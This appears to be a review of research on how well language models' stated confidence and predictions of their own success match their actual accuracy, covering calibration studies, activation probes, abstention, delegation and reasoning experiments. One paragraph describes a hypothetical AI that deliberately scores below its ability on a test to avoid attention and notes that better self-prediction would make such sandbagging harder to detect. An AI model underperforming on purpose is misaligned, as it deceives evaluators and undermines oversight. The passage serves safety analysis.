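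The confidences in this experiment were also far from being probabilities. The researchers asked about all four options of each question in turn, and since only one option is correct, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between about 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between about 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but less so about answers from the user.

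Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own process and assumes it had good reason to give the answer. Alternatively, a model trained on conversations with a competent assistant may have learned that the assistant's answers are usually right, and may continue the text accordingly.

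Calling these the model's "own" answers has two problems. The researchers inserted all four options, so the model would not have chosen at least three of them. The prompts also said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, and that alone could account for some of the gap. However, the effect also appeared on questions without answer options, where the paper describes the answers as self-generated. The average gap in stated percentages there was 10 points for school mathematics problems, 8 for questions about common misconceptions, and 17 for MMLU questions with the options removed.

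In the same paper, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured how much of the miscalibration comes from training. They used token confidence to compare each model before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after this training. Putting the question in chat format raised it only slightly more, to 0.22. A likely cause is the reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

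Overconfidence therefore seems to come mostly from training, and asking a model about what looks like its own answer makes the overconfidence worse. A three-part prompt creates this situation by asking the model how confident it is in a percentage it has just written. The experiment covered only questions with a correct answer, so the size of the effect on estimates is unknown.

### Does the number reflect anything inside the model?

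A stated confidence of 90% could be a noisy report of something the model has computed about its answer, or mostly learned phrasing that sounds right after a fluent reply. Researchers have tried to tell which by comparing the stated number with other signals from the same model.

In the broadest comparison, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 30 open-weight models answered questions from eight multiple-choice tasks and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The paper compares these ratings with the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. Within a task, the average correlation across questions was 0.135, so the ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the probabilities. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers first averaged over questions and then compared whole tasks,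 models and prompts. The question-level correlation is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model writes 9 or 10 almost every time, many different internal states end up as the same number. Models with more varied ratings showed higher correlations between their ratings and their token probabilities. The token probabilities of instruction-tuned models also cluster near 1, which lowers the correlation further because there is little variation for the ratings to match.

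Even so, the ratings contained some useful information about which answers were correct. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers collected 16 answers to each question. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy to 78.3%.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the activations of three families of small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Miao and Ungar trained probes, which are weighted sums of these activations, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts and what confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The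 activations therefore contained a fair amount of information about whether the model would be right, even when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

The two probes relied on almost unrelated combinations of activations. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their lists of weights, the similarity between them is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert},$$

which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it writes its confidence.

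That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the measurement supports. Activations are correlated, so two probes with perpendicular weights can still make similar predictions. Whether they do depends on $w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_2$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and not just on the angle between the weights. The stated confidence in this comparison also came from a prompt that asked the model to rate its chances without answering. When the model answered and rated itself in the same reply, Miao and Ungar measured how the average activations differed between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy. These two differences pointed in partly opposite directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

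Two other studies tried to find where a model's stated confidence comes from by changing activations directly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers replaced the tokens of the model's answer so that it could no longer assess the answer's quality. They then restored the original activations at a single position, the line break just after the answer, to test whether this would bring back the original confidence. The results fit a process in which the model stores information about confidence right after answering and retrieves it when it writes the number. This supports the idea that the number reports confidence the model had already computed, although the researchers allow that other mechanisms may contribute.

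*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small group of components that raise a model's stated confidence. When the researchers substituted different answers, these components responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Adjusting just ten of them greatly improved calibration. This fits the learned-phrasing reading better, but the two results are compatible, because a model may well store something right after it answers, and part of what it stores may be that it has given an answer.

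### Abstaining and delegating

If models have a usable signal of confidence, it should affect what they do as well as what they write. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this with 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of them right when it had to choose an answer. The researchers then added an option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right.

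GPT-4o's token confidence in the original test predicted when it would abstain much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. But the gain in accuracy was small given that it skipped more than half the questions. On a separate set of similar questions, its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so skipping the lowest-confidence questions should have raised accuracy much further.

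To test for causation, the researchers took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations as it answered new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions at the strongest setting towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

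The size of this effect is less surprising given that the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The difference they added may therefore include a general inclination to answer or abstain, separate from any judgement about the question. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect occurs through changes in confidence, because their measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining.

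Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models in the study, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence, but it was worse than token confidence at separating right from wrong answers. So stated confidence can reflect something that influences a model's behaviour without being a good guide to whether the answer is right.

A model's willingness to answer can change without much change in what it knows. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its token confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is about the same.

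Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests models through their choices instead of asking how confident they are. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The team aims to get as many questions right as possible, so a model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on. Ackerman had already tested each model on the questions, so he could check whether it passed on the ones it had answered incorrectly.

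A model could also play well by noticing that a question is long or comes from a difficult field, so Ackerman removed the effect of such features before correlating a model's decisions with its earlier results. He tested 17 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on four sets of questions, and the highest correlation was 0.3. Many models showed a real effect on at least one set, but few did on all four. Newer models generally did better.

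For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also compared their decisions with how widely the probabilities were spread across the answer options. The strongest correlation was nearly 0.5. This suggests that some models act on an internal signal, but that the signal only moderately predicts whether they are right.

Using the signal well also requires a sensible threshold for delegating. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, found that delegation improved accuracy by more than chance in eight of 11 models on graduate-level science questions, but in only two on short factual questions. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. In Ackerman's later tests, OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering rather than delegating.

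The most plausible reading of this evidence is that a weak internal signal affects which answers get higher numbers, while training largely determines how high the numbers are overall. That would explain why weighting votes by confidence can help even when average confidence is far too high, and why a model gives the same answer a higher percentage when it appears as the model's own. But much of the evidence about models' internals comes from small or older open models, and the relative influence of the signal and training may be different in the strongest current ones.

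### From answers to capability

Average stated confidence would have been a misleading way to compare models' ability on Sánchez's chart quiz. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 98% confidence, and Fable 5 averaged 89%. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol got the same score, and Gemini scored 13 points lower.

These tests can show whether a model's confidence helps a user decide which of its answers to check. Even this result depends on the answer key, because a correct answer that the key marks wrong counts as overconfidence. The encyclopedia article on Humanity's Last Exam cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Sánchez found that two of the 41 questions in the document test were defective. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) describes an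 automatic marker that rejected a correct list of Nobel Prize winners because the list included a middle initial.

The tasks in these tests are also unlike most of the work people want AI to do. A short factual question has one correct answer, and the model can inspect its answer before rating its confidence in it. When a model rates its confidence before answering, it has no answer to inspect, so that kind of confidence has to be tested separately. A signal about the model's own answer may not help at all in judging whether a different system could do an accountant's job.

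A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may be poorly calibrated on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, but it was overconfident by 13 points on the chart quiz and had a calibration error of 50 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers who want to rely on a model's stated confidence therefore have to test the model on questions much like the ones they will use it for.

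## Tests in which a model predicts its own success

A prediction of success is most useful before anyone has spent time or money on a task. Barkan and colleagues tested such predictions in three experiments, using short coding tasks, a series of paid contracts and long software repairs.

### Single coding tasks

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, the set of 1,140 Python tasks. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem and to reply only with a percentage. It also warned that the model might have to solve the problem later and that failure would then be "a very costly mistake", which should have encouraged caution.

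Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models and found that all of them were overconfident. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models. Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their percentages separated the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. AUROC also rose with ability among the Claude models, though most of them still ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

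### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for one coding task. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before the next offer arrived.

The researchers took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine offers can combine solvable and unsolvable tasks in 512 different orders, and the researchers used them all, so at every position half the offers were within the model's ability. If a model accepts a share $h$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per offer in dollars is

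$$\tfrac{1}{2}h-\tfrac{1}{2}f.$$

A perfect forecaster would earn $0.50. A model that accepts every offer, or a random half of them, earns nothing on average.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Being more selective allowed the differences already present in its percentages to affect its choices.

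The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. No model's average estimate fell to 50%, even after repeated failures. Some of the new caution may also have come from the prompt, which told models that if they accepted a contract and then failed, they had been overconfident and should be "more judicious in the future".

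### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own percentages. For each level of profit so far, $w$, they looked for a cut-off $p_T(w)$ such that the model accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above the cut-off and declined them when it was below. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models chose fairly consistently, but they based their choices on estimates that were too high.

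The cut-offs also give a measure of risk aversion. At the cut-off, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If $u(w)$ is the value it places on a profit of $w$, then

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w),$$

which rearranges to

$$p_T\,[u(w+1)-u(w)]=(1-p_T)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)].$$

With a cut-off of 50%, gaining a dollar and losing one count equally. With a cut-off of 70%, losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure, which explains why a small drop in their estimates could cause a large drop in the number of contracts they accepted.

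The second equation guarantees that $u$ rises with profit for any cut-off between 0 and 100%, so this rise is not the further sign of rationality that the paper takes it to be. Only the consistency of the cut-offs is evidence of rationality, and it is weaker evidence than it seems. The model wrote its decision immediately after its percentage, in the same line, so it could have made the two agree without using the percentage to decide. The apparent risk aversion could instead come from the prompt, which told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, or from models treating their own percentages as inflated, which would also require a high cut-off.

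### Estimates during long tasks

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each make up to 70 tool calls (commands run on a computer) per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. It gave one more estimate after submitting its work.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The final estimates had a significantly higher AUROC than the first ones for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and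 sometimes worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first rose quickly on the problems they went on to solve, which separated these from the problems they would fail. Confidence on the failed problems then rose slowly, and the gap closed. A model making steady progress on the wrong fix produces much the same record of files read and edits made as one working on the right fix.

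Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite trend in newer models, using 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. They asked for estimates of the chance of success before, during and after the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. Over the same stretch, GPT-5.2-Codex's average fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 87% to 67%. But confidence fell almost equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop was of little use for predicting failure.

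The opposite trends may be due to a difference in how the work was rated. In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the model that did the work also rated it. Kaddour and colleagues gave the record of the work to a separate copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion. Models tend to be less confident in answers that aren't presented as their own, so a copy that reads the work as someone else's may well rate it more harshly.

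The estimates from before and after the work were both far too high.

| Model | Tasks solved | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 points | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 55 points | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 34 points | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after seeing the finished code, although with 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the model from how difficult the task is. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it could not look up. After reading tidy code that seemed to handle the problem, it gave 82%, but the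 code failed.

Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. When they estimated their chances in advance, all three were on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

A much simpler signal can do better than a model's stated confidence during a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In comparisons of repeated attempts at the same chore, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.65. The number of steps it had already taken, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.75 in one set of results and 0.68 in another.

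### Newer models and harder tasks

In most of these tests, each model attempts each task only once, which is too few attempts to check an individual estimate. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, therefore had three models attempt each task 32 times. The tasks involved work in a computer's command line, such as configuring a server or repairing code. Before starting, each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged.

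On the easier of two task sets, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38 points. On the harder set, all three lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points. The same estimate can go with very different success rates, depending on the model. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

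GLM-5.2 had the best (lowest) Brier score on the easier set, 0.21. But it solved about 73% of its attempts, so a forecast of 73% for every task would have scored 0.20. Using each model's overall success rate in the same way would have scored 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose own estimates scored about 0.30 and 0.40. None of the three models did better than this constant forecast, even if their estimates helped to rank the tasks.

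The hardest test so far used unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The conjectures were to come from geometric analysis, which combines geometry and differential equations. After removing problems that someone had already solved and ones with faulty statements, the researchers had 87 left. The model had given these an average 62% chance of success, and it solved nine of them, or 10%.

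The model's Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.09 for a constant forecast of 10%. Its AUROC was 0.71, however, so the percentages were useful for choosing which problems to try first. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Many of its high estimates were based on a promising first step that didn't lead to a proof. The one problem it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

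The way the model chose the problems exaggerates its overconfidence. Even if its estimates were right on average, random errors would put more overestimates than underestimates on a list of problems with estimates above 50%. This probably explains some of the gap between the expected 54 successes and the actual nine, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The AUROC is also uncertain because there were few successes and some weren't independent. One argument settled two related problems, and another settled three.

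### When a prediction becomes a check

Advance estimates become harder to obtain as models reason more, because a model can do the task before giving its estimate. For example, a model asked for its chance of writing a short program can write the program in its hidden reasoning, check it, and reply "95%". The researcher then records the model's confidence in a finished draft as a prediction. Khaitan and colleagues had a similar problem when their model solved two of the conjectures while it was still compiling the list, and they left both out of the analysis.

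Barkan and colleagues set reasoning to zero in the first two experiments to prevent this, so those results describe models in a mode that people may not use for difficult work. They could allow reasoning in the third experiment because a model can't repair a large piece of software without opening its files and running commands. Kaddour and colleagues addressed the same problem by letting the model read the files before its in-advance estimate, but not change or run them.

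Other researchers rely on instructions. The prompt in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tells the model not to solve the problem and only to reflect on its confidence. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which forbids intermediate steps and includes the warning "If you start solving the problem, you are failing the task." It also limits the reply to 256 tokens, which leaves little room for a long solution. An instruction alone is hard to enforce when the reasoning is hidden. Even a model that writes no reasoning may work out part of a short answer internally before it gives the percentage.

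A three-part prompt that asks for reasoning first can cause the same problem. If the task is small, the model is likely to do it while reasoning, and the percentage then describes that draft. This may be what a user wants when deciding whether to accept an answer, but it doesn't help them decide whether to pay for an attempt, since the model has already made one. Accurate percentages on small tasks are also poor evidence that the model can predict its success on a month-long project, where it can't produce a draft before it gives the number.

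When the task is large, the model usually writes a plan in its reasoning, and the percentage may mostly reflect how convincing the plan sounds. The failed proofs in the mathematics test are an example. When the question is about another system, a solution in the reasoning shows that the task is easy for the model being asked, which may be much stronger or weaker than that system. Researchers who use such prompts should at least read the visible reasoning and separate the replies that contain a solution from those that don't. Testing whether the reasoning makes the percentage more accurate requires experiments that vary the reasoning and keep the task the same.

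### How people compare

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with four chatbots on trivia, football results, Academy Awards and a sketch-recognition game. According to Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about the study, both people and chatbots tended to predict higher scores than they got. A typical person who predicted 18 correct answers and got 15 might afterwards estimate 16, whereas the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident after the task.

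Gemini was the most extreme case. It predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. The researchers collected the data over two years, so the models are old, but the same failure to adjust appears in the contract tests and in the Sonnet models' software repairs.

Nobody has run the long coding tests on people, mainly because of the expense. Barkan and colleagues note that the AUROCs in the study by Cash and colleagues were similar to those of the models they tested. They also note that the chatbots in that study were usually at least as good as people at telling right answers from wrong ones. But most people are poorly calibrated, so they aren't a very demanding standard.

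### General self-ratings

A researcher could also skip individual tasks and ask a model how capable it is in general. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which psychologists use to measure how strongly people believe in their own ability to cope. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 to 4, including one to the effect that they can usually handle whatever comes their way. The models filled it in once with no task beforehand and again after mathematics, common-sense and summarisation tasks.

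The ratings were repeatable, with 95% identical in all three runs, but they did not track performance. Grok 4 rated itself highest overall, with 31 points out of 40 in every condition, but left key details out of two of its three summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave itself 18 points every time and did all its tasks correctly. Qwen3-30B gave itself 10 points, the lowest possible total, when it had no task, and 30 after the mathematics questions.

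The models' explanations suggest that the scores reflected how willing each model was to describe itself in human terms. Qwen3-30B rejected the idea that "effort" could apply to it, while GPT-5 interpreted the word as its capacity to work through a problem. A model that avoids such descriptions will get a low score on this questionnaire however capable it is. The ratings also changed more under questioning than when the questionnaire was repeated. When the researchers kept asking whether it was sure, Gemma 3 27B lowered one total from 21 to 10.

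The study is too small to prove that self-ratings and ability are unrelated. Every model correctly answered six of the nine task questions, those on mathematics and common sense, so only the three summaries could reveal any difference in ability. The study does show that a model can give the same number every time even if that number does not measure its ability.

### A case of extreme underconfidence

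Models can also predict failure on tasks they can do. In a test posted on an online forum, an independent researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its confidence in 12 multiplications and then for the answers, without tools. The problems ranged from two 3-digit numbers to two 14-digit numbers. Claude gave 92% for the smallest problem, 3% for the 7-digit one, and less than 0.5% for anything larger. It solved the first four and gave up on the rest.

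The researcher then told Claude to attempt every problem with full effort, solve each one by two methods, and find the error if the results differed. The researcher also told it that another copy of the model had solved all 12. Claude now got all 12 right, though its stated confidence in the hardest ones was still below 1%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were also badly underconfident on the largest problems.

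This is weak evidence about how common such underconfidence is. The researcher ran each condition four times, discarded one run as an outlier, and used the companies' chat websites, where hidden settings may affect the results. GPT and Gemini sometimes answered very large problems correctly and instantly without showing steps, so they may have used a calculator or code despite the instructions. The successful prompt also combined encouragement, a ban on giving up and a method for catching errors.

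Still, a model's chance of success depends on how much it writes, how often it checks its work and which tools it has, so a prompt that asks for that chance is ambiguous unless it specifies them. In this test, 3% was a reasonable prediction under the first prompt, because the model did give up, but it was badly wrong under the second.

### What a success prediction can show

The percentages a model gives before attempting tasks are most useful for ranking those tasks. A mathematician with time to check only 17 of the 87 conjectures would have done much better by choosing the ones the model rated highest than by choosing at random. The percentages are much less useful for predicting how many tasks the model will complete, unless someone first corrects them using its past results.

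A model can rank tasks well without self-knowledge, because some tasks are harder for all models. In the contracts experiment, the solvable tasks were ones that all the original models could solve and the unsolvable tasks were ones they all failed, so a model that simply recognised difficult programming problems could have earned the full profit. In the household simulation, the Qwen model's early estimates had an AUROC of about 0.83 between different chores. Between repeated attempts at the same chore, its first estimates had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.40, about what guessing would produce. Before an attempt begins, the model has no information about how that attempt will go.

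The ability to predict success also matters for safety. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an AI that deliberately scores below its true ability on a test to avoid attracting attention. Suppose it can solve 60% of the questions but estimates 90%, and it aims for 45%. It would fail half the questions on purpose and score 30%, which might look suspicious. Better self-prediction would make this kind of deception harder to detect.

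As on the chart quiz, average confidence is a poor way to compare models. In the SWE-bench Pro test, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before attempting the tasks averaged 99% and GPT-5.2-Codex's averaged about 70%, but Gemini solved fewer tasks.

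## Experiments on reasoning before the number

A three-part prompt asks for reasoning first, then a percentage and a confidence level, on the assumption that reasoning improves both. Researchers have tested this by asking the same questions while varying how much a model reasons before it answers. Some found that reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable, while others found that it makes models more overconfident. These results differ partly because reasoning can have several effects.

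### Three effects of reasoning

Reasoning can improve the answer. If a model's output gives 90% confidence for every answer and reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Its AUROC stays at 0.5 because the confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

Reasoning can also improve the model's estimate of how good its answer is. The model might still answer 60% of questions correctly but now state 90% confidence mostly for right answers and 50% mostly for wrong ones. Its AUROC then rises while its accuracy stays the same.

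Reasoning before giving a number may only make the estimate sound better supported. A model could write three paragraphs in favour of an answer it would have given anyway, then state 95% instead of 90%. If it did this on many questions, its average confidence would rise with no improvement in accuracy or AUROC.

If an experiment reports only expected calibration error (ECE), readers can't tell how much of a change comes from accuracy and how much from the stated confidence. The most informative experiments use questions on which reasoning hardly changes accuracy, so any improvement in ECE must come from the stated confidence.

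### Confidence partway through the reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models are language models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer, trying alternatives and reviewing their work. The paper compared six of them with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models. Every model had to reason about the question, reason about its confidence, and then pick one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

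Those 36 comparisons are not independent because three of the six reasoning models share a base model. In the paper's main tables, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode also have identical scores on every set of questions, which is probably a copying error.

Two of the six sets contain trivia questions, where reasoning adds little because a model either remembers the fact or doesn't. On one of these sets, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 got 64%. GLM-Z1 still had the better ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and AUROC (0.72 against 0.64), so more accurate answers can't explain its better calibration.

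To see when the improvement happens, the researchers cut off each model's reasoning at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they added text that ended the reasoning and made the model give an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they completed more of their reasoning, while their accuracy changed little. The ordinary models, which also reasoned step by step, showed no such trend. On one trivia set, their Brier scores were best with no reasoning.

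This method has a weakness, because reasoning models are not trained to answer without reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, had an AUROC of 0.69 on TriviaQA with its reasoning removed and 0.78 with its full reasoning. Its ordinary counterpart had 0.77, so much of this model's gain in AUROC during reasoning only made up for starting in a condition it was not trained for. The improvement over the ordinary model was much larger in ECE, which was 0.13 for the ordinary model and 0.04 for the reasoning model.

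The early and late readings also measure somewhat different things. As *CALIBER* points out, the early one is closer to confidence beforehand that the model can solve the question, and the late one is confidence afterward in a particular answer.

### Which part of the reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues next edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model continue from the edited text. They used GPT-4.1 to remove either hedging phrases, such as "maybe", or passages where the model explored alternatives and backtracked. In another version, they left out the model's reasoning about its own confidence. The results on TriviaQA were as follows.

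| Reasoning the model continued from | Correct answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Reasoning about confidence made little difference. Thinking about the question appears to help more, which matters for prompts that tell a model to think carefully about how sure it is. Without the hedging phrases, the model almost always stated either 95% or 65%. That made it overconfident, but its AUROC rose because the answers it rated at 95% were usually right and those at 65% were usually wrong.

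Removing the alternatives, which left only the steps that supported the final answer, harmed calibration the most. The model was right just as often, but its ECE was four times as high, and slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. This comes close to showing directly that reasoning can merely make an answer sound better supported. On the other trivia set, however, one-sided reasoning was slightly better than none, with an ECE of 0.34 against 0.36.

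In the test most relevant to people writing prompts, the researchers showed ordinary chat models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had them reason in the same way, without further training. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE improved by smaller amounts. The examples may also have shown the models how to use the confidence scale, so the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

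### A second model reads the reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) also studied R1-Distill-Qwen, using 270 questions, mostly trivia and mathematics. They set a reasoning budget in tokens. If the model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On the factual questions alone, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

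Podolak and Verma suspected that the reasoning helps because it makes the model write out rival answers. They therefore compared stated confidence with a method that collects rival answers directly. The model answers each question ten times without reasoning, another model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the researchers calculate the entropy of the groups,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

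where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and a split of eight to two gives 0.72. Higher entropy means more doubt.

Entropy and stated confidence after reasoning each used about 220 tokens per question. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.89 on factual questions and 0.86 on mathematics, compared with 0.84 and 0.73 for stated confidence. But the answers given after reasoning were much more accurate. On mathematics, 56% were correct, compared with 25% for the most common of the ten quick answers.

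The researchers then tested whether the reasoning contains the information behind the model's confidence. They gave a different model, GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning without the final answer or confidence. It listed the answers mentioned in the text and estimated how likely each was to be the final one. The researchers used the entropy of these estimates as a measure of doubt. At the longest budget, about 3,400 tokens, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841 for spotting wrong answers, compared with 0.851 for the original model's stated confidence.

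Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and has to work it out by writing. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that a reader can judge an answer from the reasoning about as well as the model that wrote it. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. Without any reasoning, the AUROC on factual questions was still 0.66, which is better than guessing, and Miao and Ungar's probes found information about accuracy in the activations of small models before the models wrote anything.

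### Confidence in wrong answers

The main evidence against reasoning before giving a number comes from Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On questions that a model got wrong at all three settings, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from the low to the high setting by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

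Accuracy on such questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. This means o3-mini became 7 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong. That increase is bad for a user who receives one of those answers, but we can't conclude from it whether confidence became less reliable overall.

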